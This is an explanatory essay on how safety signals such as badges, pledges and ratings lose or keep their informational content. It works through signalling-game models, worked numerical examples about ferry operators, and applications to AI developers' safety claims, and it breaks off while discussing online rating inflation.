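# How safety signals lose their meaning, and when they keep it

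## What a signal tells its receiver, and how it can stop telling it

A safety signal is anything outsiders can observe and use to infer how careful an organisation is. Examples can include a published pledge, a test score, a certificate or a decision to halt a project. Outsiders rely on these signals because they mostly can't see the care itself. Ferry passengers, for example, don't get to inspect the maintenance records, and few could understand them.

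A safety signal can start to lose its meaning when displaying it brings a benefit. If passengers prefer ferries with a safety badge, operators who take no particular care also have a reason to get one. When enough of them succeed, the badge becomes weaker evidence of care, even though its wording hasn't changed. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), Sarita Rosenstock, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne, raised this problem for companies that build artificial intelligence. Rosenstock asked how the meaning of a signal shifts over time, "especially in response to perverse incentives".

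In the theory behind her question, the sender is whoever gives off the signal (the ferry operator), and the receiver is whoever draws a conclusion from it (the passenger, or an insurer). The hidden quality is what the receiver wants to know but cannot see, which here is the care the operator takes.

### Meaning from use

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis modeled communication as a simple game. *Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) describes how chance picks a state of the world, which only the sender sees. The sender picks a signal, and the receiver sees the signal and picks an act. Each state has exactly one right act, and both players gain if the receiver chooses it. Lewis's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), is the sexton who hangs lanterns in a belfry for Paul Revere: none if the British soldiers are staying put, one if they are coming by land, two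 if by sea. Two lanterns don't resemble the sea, and one for sea and two for land would have worked equally well, provided that both men followed the same rule.

So a signal's meaning depends on the pattern of who sends it and when, not on its shape or wording. Brian Skyrms, who took up the game from Lewis, showed that the players don't need to understand what they are doing. In one of his models, the sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls whose colours stand for signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, filled with balls whose colours stand for acts. Both draw at random. After a success, each adds another ball of the colour just drawn to the urn it came from. With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, it has been proved that the pair will, with probability one, end up using signals that match the states perfectly.

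The information in a safety pledge such as "Safety comes first" depends on how it is used. If every ferry operator in the harbour prints the sentence on its tickets, a passenger can't use it to tell which operators are safer.

Birch (2014), in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, objects to Skyrms's account that if a signal means whatever goes along with it, no signal can ever be false. Vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard call when they see a cheetah. We would like to call this a mistake, but on Skyrms's account the call means "leopard or cheetah" and is therefore true. Birch's solution is to take a signal's meaning from the nearest state of affairs in which each situation has its own signal. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, instead take it from the encounters in which sender and receiver want the same thing. For example, the name on a designer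 handbag gets its meaning from the shops that sell the real bags, even if street vendors selling plastic copies account for most of its use.

The two repairs disagree in some odd cases, but both separate what a signal literally claims from what a receiver can learn by seeing it. A careless operator who puts up the badge makes a false claim, and that claim stays the same however many other careless operators do likewise. But as more of them do, receivers learn less from the badge. The content that matters for erosion is therefore how much seeing the signal, or seeing that it is missing, changes what a well-informed receiver should believe.

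### Rosenstock's framework for AI developers

Rosenstock uses the term "beneficence signaling" for all the ways AI developers can express that their technology, and the way they build it, is good for society. The term covers ethics principles, scores on fairness metrics, press releases, agreements to let auditors in, and anything else outsiders can observe, including what a company leaves unsaid. A statement of commitment, however it is worded, signals ethical intent only if the companies that issue such statements reliably behave better than those that do not.

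She asks three questions about any signal. One concerns its fakeability, which is how easily the signal can be sent successfully without doing the thing it stands for. Thomson's gazelles leap high in the air when they see a predator, which a slow or sick gazelle can hardly do. Poisonous frogs signal their poison with bright colours, but harmless frogs can have bright colours too. Most signals are easier to fake than the gazelle's and harder to fake than the frog's, and a disadvantage to the sender can partly make up for a signal being easy to fake.

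Context also affects what a signal tells its receiver. A company's ethics principles may honestly report what the staff who drafted them intend and still be useless for predicting what the company will do. Context can also make a signal seem more credible than it is. People assume that a university paper or a government document is written mainly to inform them. Rosenstock worries that AI developers could "launder" signals through such channels, perhaps without meaning to, so that readers mistake a commercial message for a disinterested one.

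Her remaining question, about change over time, leads her to Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She treats the measure as a public signal that people adopted because it correlated with the quality. Once somebody rewards the signal in a way that could in principle be separated from the quality, people pursue the reward, and the correlation gradually disappears. Her example is the often-repeated story that a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India led people to breed cobras.

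Another of her examples fits the adage less neatly. Teachers used to take a student's essay as evidence that the student had learned something, and after ChatGPT many of them no longer could. Essays had long earned marks, and that reward hadn't changed, but it had become much easier to produce an essay without learning anything. A signal can therefore lose content because the stakes (what a sender gains by being believed) rise, or because faking gets easier while the stakes stay the same.

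Goodhart's adage is also rather loose as a law. It gives no rate of decay and leaves open whether the decay stops short of zero. Rosenstock herself argues that it often does stop, or at least slows down, because gross deception on a large scale destroys the trust it depends on. Suppose a vendor sells a bag marked 5 kg that holds 2 kg of rice. The buyer will conclude that this vendor is a cheat, but will still trust other vendors' labels. If most vendors did it, buyers would stop reading labels, and false labels would no longer fool anyone.

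Small deceptions in vague terms last longer. A "bushel" or a "unit" can shrink a little without anyone being able to identify a lie. Rosenstock compares this to shrinkflation, where sellers put slightly less in the packet at the same price. Buyers eventually notice and adjust, but by then the sellers may have reduced the quantity again. The word keeps some connection with the quantity, because buyers still find it worth attending to, but it never fully recovers its meaning. Safety language also seems to be full of vague terms. The practices described as "rigorous testing" or "appropriate safeguards" can weaken a good deal before the descriptions become false.

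How quickly receivers adjust depends on what they can find out. AI developers nearly always know more about their systems than users or regulators do, and Rosenstock expects the technology to widen that gap. Receivers who underestimate how common deception is will trust signals for longer than they should. Her account of the mechanism is plausible, but she offers it as a conceptual framework, without following a case over several years or giving a way to measure how much content a signal has lost.

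### Content in bits

A number is available from the theory of information. Skyrms's measure, which Birch sets out step by step, compares the probability of a state once the receiver has seen the signal with its probability beforehand. Divide the first by the second and take the logarithm to base 2:

log₂ [ P(state | signal) / P(state) ]

The result is positive if the signal makes the state more likely, negative if the signal makes the state less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. The unit is the bit, which is the amount a person learns from being told how a fair coin landed.

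Now suppose that half of all ferry operators are careful, that 90% of the careful ones show a safety badge, and that 10% of the careless ones show it too. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an operator with a badge is careful:

P(careful | badge) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 90%

The badge raises the probability of care from 50% to 90%, a change of log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. It lowers the probability of carelessness from 50% to 10%, a change of −2.32 bits. Weighting each change by its new probability gives 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits for a badge. A missing badge also gives 0.53 bits, because the numbers are symmetrical. The mutual information between the badge and care is the average over both cases, so it is 0.53 bits too. Its maximum in this harbour is one bit, reached when the presence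 or absence of a badge distinguishes care from carelessness with certainty.

Let more of the careless operators acquire the badge, while the careful ones carry on as before:

| Careless operators with a badge | All operators with a badge | Chance of care if the badge is there | Chance of care if it is missing | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 70% | 64% | 17% | 0.15 bits |
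| 80% | 85% | 53% | 33% | 0.01 bits |

The signal's content falls steeply at first, and nearly three-quarters of it is gone by the time half of the careless operators have a badge. If 90% of them had one, no content would be left, because careful and careless operators would show the badge equally often.

In the last row, a badge raises the chance that an operator is careful only from 50% to 53%, which hardly helps a passenger, but the column for missing badges shows that an operator without one is still twice as likely to be careless as careful. A missing badge gives about 0.08 bits of information and a badge about 0.0025, some thirty times less. The average information is low because only 15% of operators lack the badge. So a passenger choosing among operators with badges should ignore the badges, while an inspector deciding which boats to visit first can still make good use of the list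 of operators without them.

All of this assumes a receiver who knows how common imitation is. A passenger who still believes in the first row when the second is true will put 90% on a badge that warrants 64%. Once receivers learn how common imitation is, they are no longer misled, but the signal still gives them less information than it used to. *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives an example with fireflies. A firefly exploring a patch of forest has a one-in-three chance of finding a mate there, a one-in-six chance of finding a predator, and otherwise finds nothing. At first only mates flash, so a flash always means a mate. Then the predators evolve the same flash, and their first victims are badly deceived. After the species has adapted, the fireflies correctly treat a flash as a mate with probability two-thirds and a predator with probability one-third.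 But the flash now carries 1 bit of information instead of 1.58, and the fireflies have no way to get the difference back.

### Separating, pooling and the states in between

At one extreme, which game theorists call a separating state, senders with the quality behave differently from senders without it, so the receiver can tell them apart. At the other, a pooling state, all senders send the same signal, which then carries no information. In the version Skyrms describes, the sender ignores the state of the world and the receiver ignores the signal. *Communication and Common Interest* (2013) gives the reasoning that leads to pooling: when lying is common, receivers have no reason to listen, and senders then have no reason to talk.

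Much real signalling seems to stop short of that. Partly honest signalling is a stable state in which some senders imitate honest ones and receivers respond only part of the time, so the signal still carries some information. Capuchin monkeys may be an example. In field experiments that Skyrms and Barrett recount, researchers put pieces of banana on feeding platforms, and low-ranking monkeys gave false predator alarms to scare their superiors away from the food. Nearby dominant monkeys fled about 40% of the time. That rate fits the pattern, but establishing it would also require knowing how often the same monkeys flee from genuine alarms and whether the rates hold steady. There is also some evidence from people. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports that partly informative communication developed when Rubin and colleagues had participants play a laboratory signalling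 game with conflicting interests.

The middle row of the badge table could be a state of this kind, or a harbour still moving towards pooling. The percentages alone don't show which, because the answer depends on whether the careless operators without badges would still gain by getting one. Their gain depends on what a badge costs them, what penalties they risk and how strongly passengers still respond to badges.

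### Four ways to lose content

The theory covers imitation most fully, but signals can also lose their meaning in other ways, and an observer who looks only for cheats will miss them. The ferry operators can illustrate each.

- Imitation: senders without the quality send the signal. An operator with rotten lifeboats hires a consultant to write a convincing badge application, and leaves the lifeboats as they are.
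- Crowding at the top: marks rise on a scale with a highest mark, until different qualities share it. Inspectors who used to award between 60 and 95 points out of 100 grow lenient, and soon almost every ferry has 100.
- Redefinition: the name of the signal stays and the requirement changes. The badge once called for a yearly inspection of the hull, and now calls for a signed statement that the hull is sound.
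- Selective showing: a sender obtains several results and displays the favourable ones. An operator pays for five inspections and frames the one that it passed.

An issuer can redefine a badge without any operator being dishonest, since every holder of the new badge meets the new requirement. Relaxing the requirement makes the badge less informative, but tightening it so that hardly any careless operator could earn the badge would make it more informative. The danger is that passengers will keep interpreting the badge by the old requirement.

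Showing only the best results can make a signal less informative even when every inspection is honest. Suppose that a careless operator passes an inspection one time in ten and a careful one nine times in ten, as in the first row of the table, and that inspections are independent. An operator who may try five times and show the best result will pass at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, if careless, and almost certainly if careful. If every operator does this, a displayed pass means a 71% chance of care instead of 90%. Passengers could recover most of the lost information if they knew how many inspections each operator had paid for. Rosenstock describes a milder form as ordinary business practice, in which a company emphasizes a metric on which its product does well and omits a related one on which it does badly. She traces the effect to the philosopher Paul Grice's observation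 that listeners assume a speaker is giving them as much information as the conversation calls for. The company's announcement contains nothing untrue, but readers make a charitable guess about what it omits.

It is tempting to diagnose all this from rising marks, and the inference is unsafe. Between the first and second rows of the table, the share of operators with a badge goes from 50% to 70% because careless ones imitate. Now go back to the first row and suppose instead that many operators mend their ways, so that 80% of them are careful. Careful operators still show the badge 90% of the time and careless ones 10%. The share with a badge rises to 74%, slightly more than imitation produced, but a badge now means a 97% chance of care. (Mutual information does fall here, from 0.53 to 0.36 bits, only because passengers have less left to find out. For comparisons over time it is safer to look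 at how much more often careful operators show the badge than careless ones, which is nine times in both periods.)

Even true inflation, where the same quality earns a higher score than it used to, can be harmless. If inspectors add ten points to every score, a ferry that had 60 gets 70 and one that had 80 gets 90, and a passenger who knows about the change can subtract it. Scores lose information when they reach the top of the scale, so that ferries at 92 and 98 both get 100, or when some inspectors add twenty points and others none, so that the score partly reflects who did the inspecting. A rise in the average score doesn't show whether either has happened. To find out, someone has to measure care separately and check whether higher scores still go with more care.

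## Models of imitation, inflation and lasting honesty

Whether a careless operator seeks a safety badge depends on how the benefits of having it compare with the burden of getting it. The economist Michael Spence built a theory of signalling on this comparison in 1973, with education as the signal and a worker's ability as the hidden quality. *Signalling*, a textbook chapter on the model, explains that it depends on education being less of a burden for able workers than for others. If employers pay graduates more, able workers may find a degree worth the effort while the others don't. Employers can then tell them apart, even if they learn nothing useful for the job while studying.

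### The price of imitation

A signal separates senders when the reward R for being believed lies between two costs:

cost to careful senders < R < cost to careless senders

Suppose a safety badge brings any ferry operator £10,000 in extra profit. A careful operator spends £3,000 to get it, mostly on paperwork, because its boats are already in order. A careless operator would have to spend £12,000 on borrowed lifeboats and paint to cover the rust. Careful operators gain £7,000 and careless ones would lose £2,000, so only the careful ones apply.

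Then a consultant works out what the inspectors look at, and the careless operator's cost falls to 4. Imitation now earns 6, and the badge no longer separates. Punishment can restore the separation if it is severe enough. Let p be the chance that inspectors catch an imitator, and F the fine. Imitation stops paying when

10 − 4 − pF < 0, that is, when pF > 6

If inspectors catch one imitator in ten, the fine has to exceed 60, which is six times what the badge is worth.

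The necessary fine grows with the reward. Because pF must exceed R − 4, a badge worth 20 needs an expected fine above 16, or an actual fine above 160 if detection stays at one in ten. Doubling the reward from 10 to 20 therefore multiplies the necessary fine by more than two and a half. If the regulator leaves the fine at 70, a badge that worked at R = 10 will fail at R = 20 because the reward is larger, even if nobody has become less honest or better at cheating.

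Heavy fines also need accurate inspectors. A fine of 70 with one-in-ten detection costs an imitator 7 on average, which is enough to deter it. But if the inspectors also fine one careful operator in ten by mistake, a careful operator pays 3 for the badge and 7 in expected fines, and has nothing left of the 10. (These sums let an imitator keep its extra profit after the inspectors catch it. If it has to hand the profit back, any fine above 50 will do.)

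### When only some careless senders imitate

If there are no fines and a badge still costs a careless operator 4, the harbour can settle into partly honest signalling, where some careless operators get badges and passengers still give badges some weight. If every careless operator got a badge and passengers stopped looking at them, nobody would pay 4 for one. The same numbers determine where between these extremes the harbour settles.

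Let half of all operators be careful, and let passengers choose an operator with a badge only if the chance that it is careful is at least two-thirds. If every careful operator has a badge and a share s of the careless ones do too, that chance is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5s) = 1 / (1 + s)

It equals two-thirds when s is one-half. With fewer imitators, passengers would respond to every badge, and more of the careless operators would want one. With more imitators, passengers would ignore badges and the imitators would give up. At one-half, passengers do equally well by responding to badges or ignoring them, so they can respond part of the time.

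Passengers must respond just often enough to leave careless operators also undecided about applying. A badge costs a careless operator 4 and brings in 10 when passengers respond, so passengers must respond 40% of the time. Careful operators keep applying because 40% of 10 still covers their cost of 3, but their gain has shrunk from 7 to 1. Passengers now get 0.31 bits of information about each operator's care, down from 1 bit before the consultant arrived.

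In this state, the passengers' threshold determines how many careless operators imitate, while the operators' costs and rewards determine how often passengers respond. If the reward doubles to 20, the response rate falls from 40% to 20%, but half of the careless operators still imitate. With the original reward, a fine that costs imitators 2 on average doesn't reduce their number either, but raises the response rate from 40% to 60%.

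The oddity comes from receivers who can only answer yes or no. An insurer, by contrast, can offer a discount in proportion to the chance of care. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models graded receivers of this sort. With them, imitation spreads until the expected reward, which is 10 times the chance of care, has fallen to the cost of imitation. Putting the harbour's numbers into his formula gives the last two columns here:

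| Cost of imitation | Careless who imitate (yes-or-no receivers) | How often receivers respond | Careless who imitate (graded receivers) | Chance of care behind a badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 90% | 11% | 90% |
| 8 | 50% | 80% | 25% | 80% |
| 6 | 50% | 60% | 67% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 40% | 100% | 50% |

As imitation gets easier, the badge becomes less informative if receivers can vary their response by degree, until all operators show it. If receivers can only answer yes or no, the badge stays equally informative but they act on it less and less, which a researcher who only counted imitators would miss.

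A stable state can be one that no population ever reaches. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, tested this by simulating a game about begging. A child is either needy or healthy and may send a costly signal, and its parent decides whether to give it food. If the signal costs enough, only needy children send it. If it costs less, there is a partly honest state (their "hybrid equilibrium") in which all needy children and some healthy ones signal, and the parent sometimes gives food in response.

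Kane and Zollman drew 1,000 versions of the game at random, started each from 1,000 random mixes of strategies, and let the more successful strategies spread. In almost half of the versions with a burdensome signal, hardly any starting mixes led to full honesty. They then gave the children both a burdensome signal and an easy one. In the vast majority of games, the population was more likely to end up partly honest than fully honest. Partly honest signalling became hard to reach only when the signal was almost no burden to send.

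The simulated populations also tend to cycle near the partly honest state. In the harbour, trust in badges would attract imitators, who would destroy that trust and then drop out, allowing trust to return. A fall in imitation over a year or two could therefore be part of such a cycle and not a result of reform.

How often these states evolve in a simulation is weak evidence of how often they arise among firms, which can plan ahead and copy each other. Kane and Zollman also left out mutation and chance, and compared full honesty with only one of several rival explanations. For case studies, the more useful lesson is that a partly honest state can look like a separating state with some noise. Telling them apart requires data on receivers as well as senders, because receivers in a partly honest state differ in how they respond to the same signal.

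### Whether honesty has to be expensive

Kane and Zollman challenged the handicap principle, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. According to this principle, signals are honest because they are wasteful. A peacock's train, for example, is believable because only a strong bird can carry it. People often reason the same way about companies and take a large expense as proof that a company means what it says.

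Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, argue that signals don't have to be costly to be honest. In their mathematical model, the cost to honest senders can be high, zero or negative, and it has no effect on whether honesty is stable. Stability depends on the trade-off between costs and benefits that each kind of sender would face if it changed its signal.

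Spence's condition already implies that a badge can separate careful operators from careless ones without a net cost to the careful ones. Suppose the inspection finds a fuel leak and saves a careful operator more than the paperwork costs, so that the badge's net cost is −1. If the reward is 10 and the badge costs careless operators 12, it separates the two groups as well as before. If the badge instead costs careful operators 9 and careless ones 9.5, both groups gain by getting it, so it doesn't separate them even though everyone who has one made a real sacrifice.

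*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports an experiment that supports the trade-off view, with some qualifications. In a game played by 196 students in Budapest, a sender of high or low quality chose between two signals, and a receiver decided whether to give the sender a resource. Both kinds of sender earned 1,200 forints if they got it, and receivers earned money by giving it only to high-quality senders. The experiment separately varied what high-quality senders paid for the stronger signal (100 forints, nothing, or minus 100) and how the extra cost of that signal differed between the two kinds of sender. In the version that met Spence's condition, the stronger signal cost high-quality senders 200 forints more than the weaker one, and low-quality senders 1,500 more.

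In that version, 71% of signals matched the sender's quality, compared with 56% when the extra cost was the same for everyone and 49% when the two signals cost the same. The amount high-quality senders paid made no significant difference, with honesty between 57% and 60% in all three groups. But even under Spence's condition, receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time, while the theory predicts that they would always be right. A signal that could separate senders may also take time to do so. About 65% of high-quality senders had moved to the stronger signal by the end of the 20-round game.

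### Claims that everyone inflates

Many safety signals are claims on a scale, such as a score or a rating, unlike a badge, which is either present or absent. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies a sender that knows its own quality, wants to seem better than it is, and faces a penalty for any difference between its claim and the truth. Each further step of exaggeration adds a larger penalty than the last. The penalty may come from the risk of an audit, the work of falsifying a report, or a dislike of lying.

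In the solutions that Kartik studies, almost every sender claims to be better than it is, and the receiver knows this and marks the claims down. Nobody is fooled on average, but senders keep exaggerating because the receiver would also mark down an honest claim and think the sender worse than it is. The exaggeration harms the senders and brings them no benefit. Kartik gives the example of brokerage analysts, whose recommendations tend to be too favourable when their firms do business with the companies they rate.

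Suppose that every operator adds one point to its own mark on a five-point scale. A passenger who knows this can subtract the point for operators that deserve 1, 2 or 3, but can't distinguish those that deserve 4 from those that deserve 5, because both claim the top mark. If equal numbers of operators deserve each mark, an honest scale gives 2.32 bits of information and the inflated scale gives 1.92. If every operator adds two points, three different qualities share the top mark and the scale gives 1.37 bits. If every operator adds three, it gives 0.72.

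In Kartik's general result, too, weaker senders' claims reveal how strong they are, while stronger senders cluster at the top. Claims stay close to the truth when lying hurts the sender a lot, but become extremely inflated, with many senders clustered at the top, when it hurts little. Some clustering occurs however much lying hurts, so a cluster of top marks doesn't prove that nobody is checking. The size of the cluster, and whether it grows, would be better evidence.

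Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, look instead at scales without a highest value, such as forecasts of a share price. On these scales, every sender can exaggerate as much as it likes and senders of different quality need not make the same claim, so a receiver who knows the pattern of exaggeration can work out the truth exactly. On the ferry scale, this would mean letting the best operators claim 6.

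Receivers who take claims literally do worse. On the inflated ferry scale, they overrate every operator except those that deserve 5. Kartik and colleagues show that the presence of such receivers can be enough to sustain inflation, even if senders lose nothing by lying, because senders gain by misleading them. In one version of the model, an analyst cares about the average reaction of the whole market. Informed investors see through its forecast, but the analyst still gets exactly the average reaction it wants because credulous investors react strongly enough to make up the difference. Kartik and colleagues suggest this as a reason to require financial firms to separate research from investment banking. Informed investors don't need the rule, and the firms may not want to adopt it voluntarily.

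Discounting also becomes harder if senders measure themselves against different standards. An auditor may assign a risk rating from an internal checklist that nobody else sees, and find it hard to depart from that checklist whether or not it is right. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) analyses reports of this type. Making senders follow a private standard more closely can pass on the standard's errors along with the facts. Reports can also still crowd at the ends of a limited scale.

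Kartik also lets senders be vague or say nothing without penalty. If senders can withhold information but cannot lie, receivers can usually infer what a silent sender is withholding. The best operators publish their results, so passengers think less of those who don't. The best of the silent operators then do better by publishing too, and so on until only the worst have a reason to keep quiet. When lying costs nothing and interests conflict strongly, the receiver learns nothing from either claims or silence. Intermediate lying costs produce outcomes between these extremes.

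### When some senders are better at gaming

A receiver can subtract inflation if all senders of the same quality inflate by the same amount. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, drop that assumption. In their model, senders differ both in what they would do if nobody were watching (the "natural action") and in how easily they can raise their result (their "gaming ability"). A high result may reflect either, and as the stakes rise, results become more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions.

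To see why, suppose that differences in maintenance give ferry scores a standard deviation of 10 points, and that differences in skill at preparing for inspections, which are unrelated to maintenance, add variation with a standard deviation of 5. Variances add, so maintenance accounts for 100 / (100 + 25), or 80%, of the variance in scores. If the rewards then rise until every operator gets twice as many points from preparation, the standard deviation due to preparation doubles to 10 and the share of variance due to maintenance falls to 100 / (100 + 100), or 50%.

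Frankel and Kartik also conclude that showing a signal to more people can make it less informative for those who already use it. If banks began to set ferry operators' interest rates by their inspection scores, operators would have more at stake in those scores, and passengers would learn less from them.

In practice, higher stakes can also make a signal more informative. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, uses a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school accountability exam or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider when the stakes were high, which fits the idea that wealthier students paid for test preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores predicted college performance better than the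 low-stakes scores did. Preparation may have gone along with things that also help at college, or some students may have barely tried when nothing depended on the result. Higher stakes are harmful if the effort they prompt is unrelated to the quality the receiver cares about, which is not the case when an operator repairs its boats because an inspection is coming.

### Manipulation over time

Most of these models treat signalling as a single event. In *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021), an investor instead watches a startup's performance reports over time and can withdraw permanently when an opportunity arises. A viable startup's reported performance fluctuates randomly but rises on average, while a weak startup's does so only if it spends money to inflate the reports.

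A weak startup that cares little about the future never inflates its results. A more patient one inflates most when its reputation has fallen to the point at which the investor would pull out. It has less reason to inflate while its reputation is good, and little to save once its reputation is very bad. Expected performance therefore falls with reputation at first, then rises again just before the investor is ready to leave. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies such as Luckin Coffee and Theranos reported impressive figures shortly before their backers lost faith. They chose these examples after the fact, and a test of the model would also need to include companies that failed without a final surge.

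When the investor can withdraw at short notice, it does best with reports of intermediate precision. It would learn nothing from figures that were pure noise. If the figures had almost no noise, a weak startup that reported honestly would expose itself at once, so it would inflate nearly all the time, and the investor would again learn almost nothing useful. When chances to withdraw are rare, a weak startup has less reason to inflate, and greater precision helps the investor. In the limit where both sides become extremely patient, the reports contain no useful information.

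### Cheaper imitation through AI

Vaccari's model explains how imitation might become easier. Job applicants of high or low ability send written applications to an employer, who can't see whether they used an AI tool. The tool saves weaker applicants more effort, so they start paying for it at a lower standard of writing than stronger applicants do.

In one of his numerical examples, each extra unit of quality takes a weaker applicant 10 units of effort and a stronger one 8 if they write unaided. The tool charges a membership fee and nothing for use, so a weaker applicant who has joined needs only 0.01 units of effort, for editing. For a while, the weaker applicant can improve an application with far less effort than a stronger one who still writes by hand, so a slightly better letter is not evidence of a stronger applicant. To stand out, a stronger applicant has to write a much better letter,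 and if that takes more effort than recognition is worth, everyone sends the same letter.

Alternatively, the letters may still separate applicants, but at a higher standard that takes more work to reach, and the extra work can outweigh what the tool saves. Such waste can be large. In *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Frankel and Kartik (2026) find that in a contest with N candidates and one winner, signalling uses up (N − 1)/N of the surplus, which is half with two candidates and nine-tenths with ten.

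Employers can also use evidence that the tool can't produce, such as a supervised work trial. Vaccari finds that enough of this evidence always separates strong applicants from weak ones, but a modest amount may not. When employers demand more trials, the company selling the tool may find it more profitable to serve weaker applicants instead of stronger ones, and may then redesign and reprice the tool so that employers learn less than before. Vaccari cites studies by Galdin and Silbert (2025) and by Cui and colleagues (2025), which found that written applications became less informative. Cui and colleagues also found that employers paid more attention to work histories.

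### Four kinds of costly signal

Spence's condition specifies how costs must differ between senders, but not which kinds of cost could differ that way. International relations scholars have studied this question further because governments constantly need to show that they mean what they say. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits the political scientist James Fearon with distinguishing "tying hands" from "sinking costs" in 1997. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added instalment costs and reducible costs. The four kinds differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes the amount. The examples in the table come from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University that has applied these categories to AI.

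| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Only a sender that breaks its word pays | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk | Now | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | Now | The sender can earn some of it back | Investment in more interpretable models |

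In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the four kinds to the hard question of how the United States could convince rival governments that it wouldn't use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. Sunk costs work badly here because an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it will bear any sunk cost that the restrained one would. The same could happen in the harbour. Suppose careless operators make more money per passenger because they save on maintenance, and so value the badge at 15, while careful ones value it at 10. If the badge costs everyone the same, careless operators will pay any price that careful ones would. Instalment costs have the same weakness, since the sender bears them however it behaves.

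Tying hands works differently because the penalty falls only on those who break the promise. This penalty is the pF of the earlier sums, except that the sender exposes itself to it voluntarily. Somebody must still notice the broken promise and want to punish it. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a government for breaking its word to an adversary if the country gained by it. A deposit that the sender forfeits for misconduct, a form of reducible cost, doesn't depend on public anger, but someone trustworthy must hold the money and judge the conduct. The deposit must also be large enough. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, a ferry operator's deposit would have to exceed 60, as the fine did.

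Receivers may believe costly signals that don't deserve it. In Quek's experiments, every kind of signal made senders more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolute they judged a leader to be. These results concern what receivers believe, not whether they are right. Sunk costs may also work better for a state that wants to prove it will fight than for one that wants to prove its restraint. But a careless company has good reason to deceive outsiders with a large expense if it knows they find such expenses convincing and it would gain as much from being believed as a careful company would.

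### Conditions to look for in a case

Each model yields something that an observer could check, given some measure of the hidden quality that is independent of the signal.

| What to look for | Source | What the model assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation spreads once the stakes exceed the cost of faking plus the expected penalty | Spence | Senders know the costs and odds, and can't change their quality |
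| Receivers respond only part of the time, and imitation and trust rise and fall in turn | Kane and Zollman | Senders and receivers copy what has worked |
| Honesty depends on what the signal would cost a careless sender, whatever careful senders pay | Számadó and colleagues | Senders and receivers settle into a stable state |
| Marks below the top still rank senders correctly, and errors collect at the top | Kartik | Receivers know the pattern of inflation |
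| After the stakes rise, scores follow quality less closely and skill at gaming more closely | Frankel and Kartik | Gaming ability differs between senders |
| A weak sender's results improve just before its backers leave | Ekmekci and colleagues | Backers can only stay or leave for good |
| Cheaper imitation raises the required standard, or makes different senders look the same | Vaccari | Receivers can't see how senders produced the signal |

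The assumption that quality stays fixed matters most for safety. A company's care can get worse. Patell and Guest discuss this for states as the "type shift" problem, in which a promise may be sincere when a government makes it but mean little once other people are in charge. Care can also improve. Suppose a careless ferry operator could repair its boats and earn the badge properly for 7 in all. It would gain 3 by doing so and 6 by faking, so an expected fine just above 3 would make repair the better choice. Deterring an operator that could only fake the badge or go without it took an expected fine above 6. A reward that attracts imitators may therefore improve safety if detection is reasonably good and real improvement doesn't cost much more than faking.

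These models also assume that senders produce their own signals and that the requirements don't change. But badges, ratings and certificates usually come from a separate issuer, who may earn more by being lenient, may depend on the senders for income, and can change the requirements. Spence's condition still applies to the senders, but the cost of imitation then depends partly on what the issuer gains by keeping it high or letting it fall.

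## Online star ratings and college grades

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen substantially in five online marketplaces. Buyers who rate sellers are issuers, like the agencies that rate debt. Their ratings rose even though buyers, unlike the agencies, usually earn nothing from the people they rate and so seem to have little reason to be lenient.

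The 2019 version of *Reputation Inflation*, a working paper, mainly examines a site where employers hire people for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. It reports that the average rating there rose from 3.74 stars out of five at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, with almost half of the increase in 2007 alone. The share of contracts with a perfect five rose from 33% to 85%, while the share with three stars or fewer fell from nearly 30% to almost none.

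The other four marketplaces are a rival site for remote work, a home-sharing site, a site for renting out a durable good and a site for services. Average ratings rose on all four, although they sell different things and match buyers with sellers differently. All five sites prevent users from answering a bad rating with another bad rating. On the main site, for example, employer and worker have 14 days to rate each other, and neither sees the other's rating before giving their own. So revenge through the rating system can't explain the increase.

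### Happier customers or lower standards

Ratings could have risen because the work got better, for example if the site improved its search tools or weak workers left. To find out, Filippas and colleagues needed a second measure of satisfaction whose standards had changed less, so they used the comments that employers write alongside their stars.

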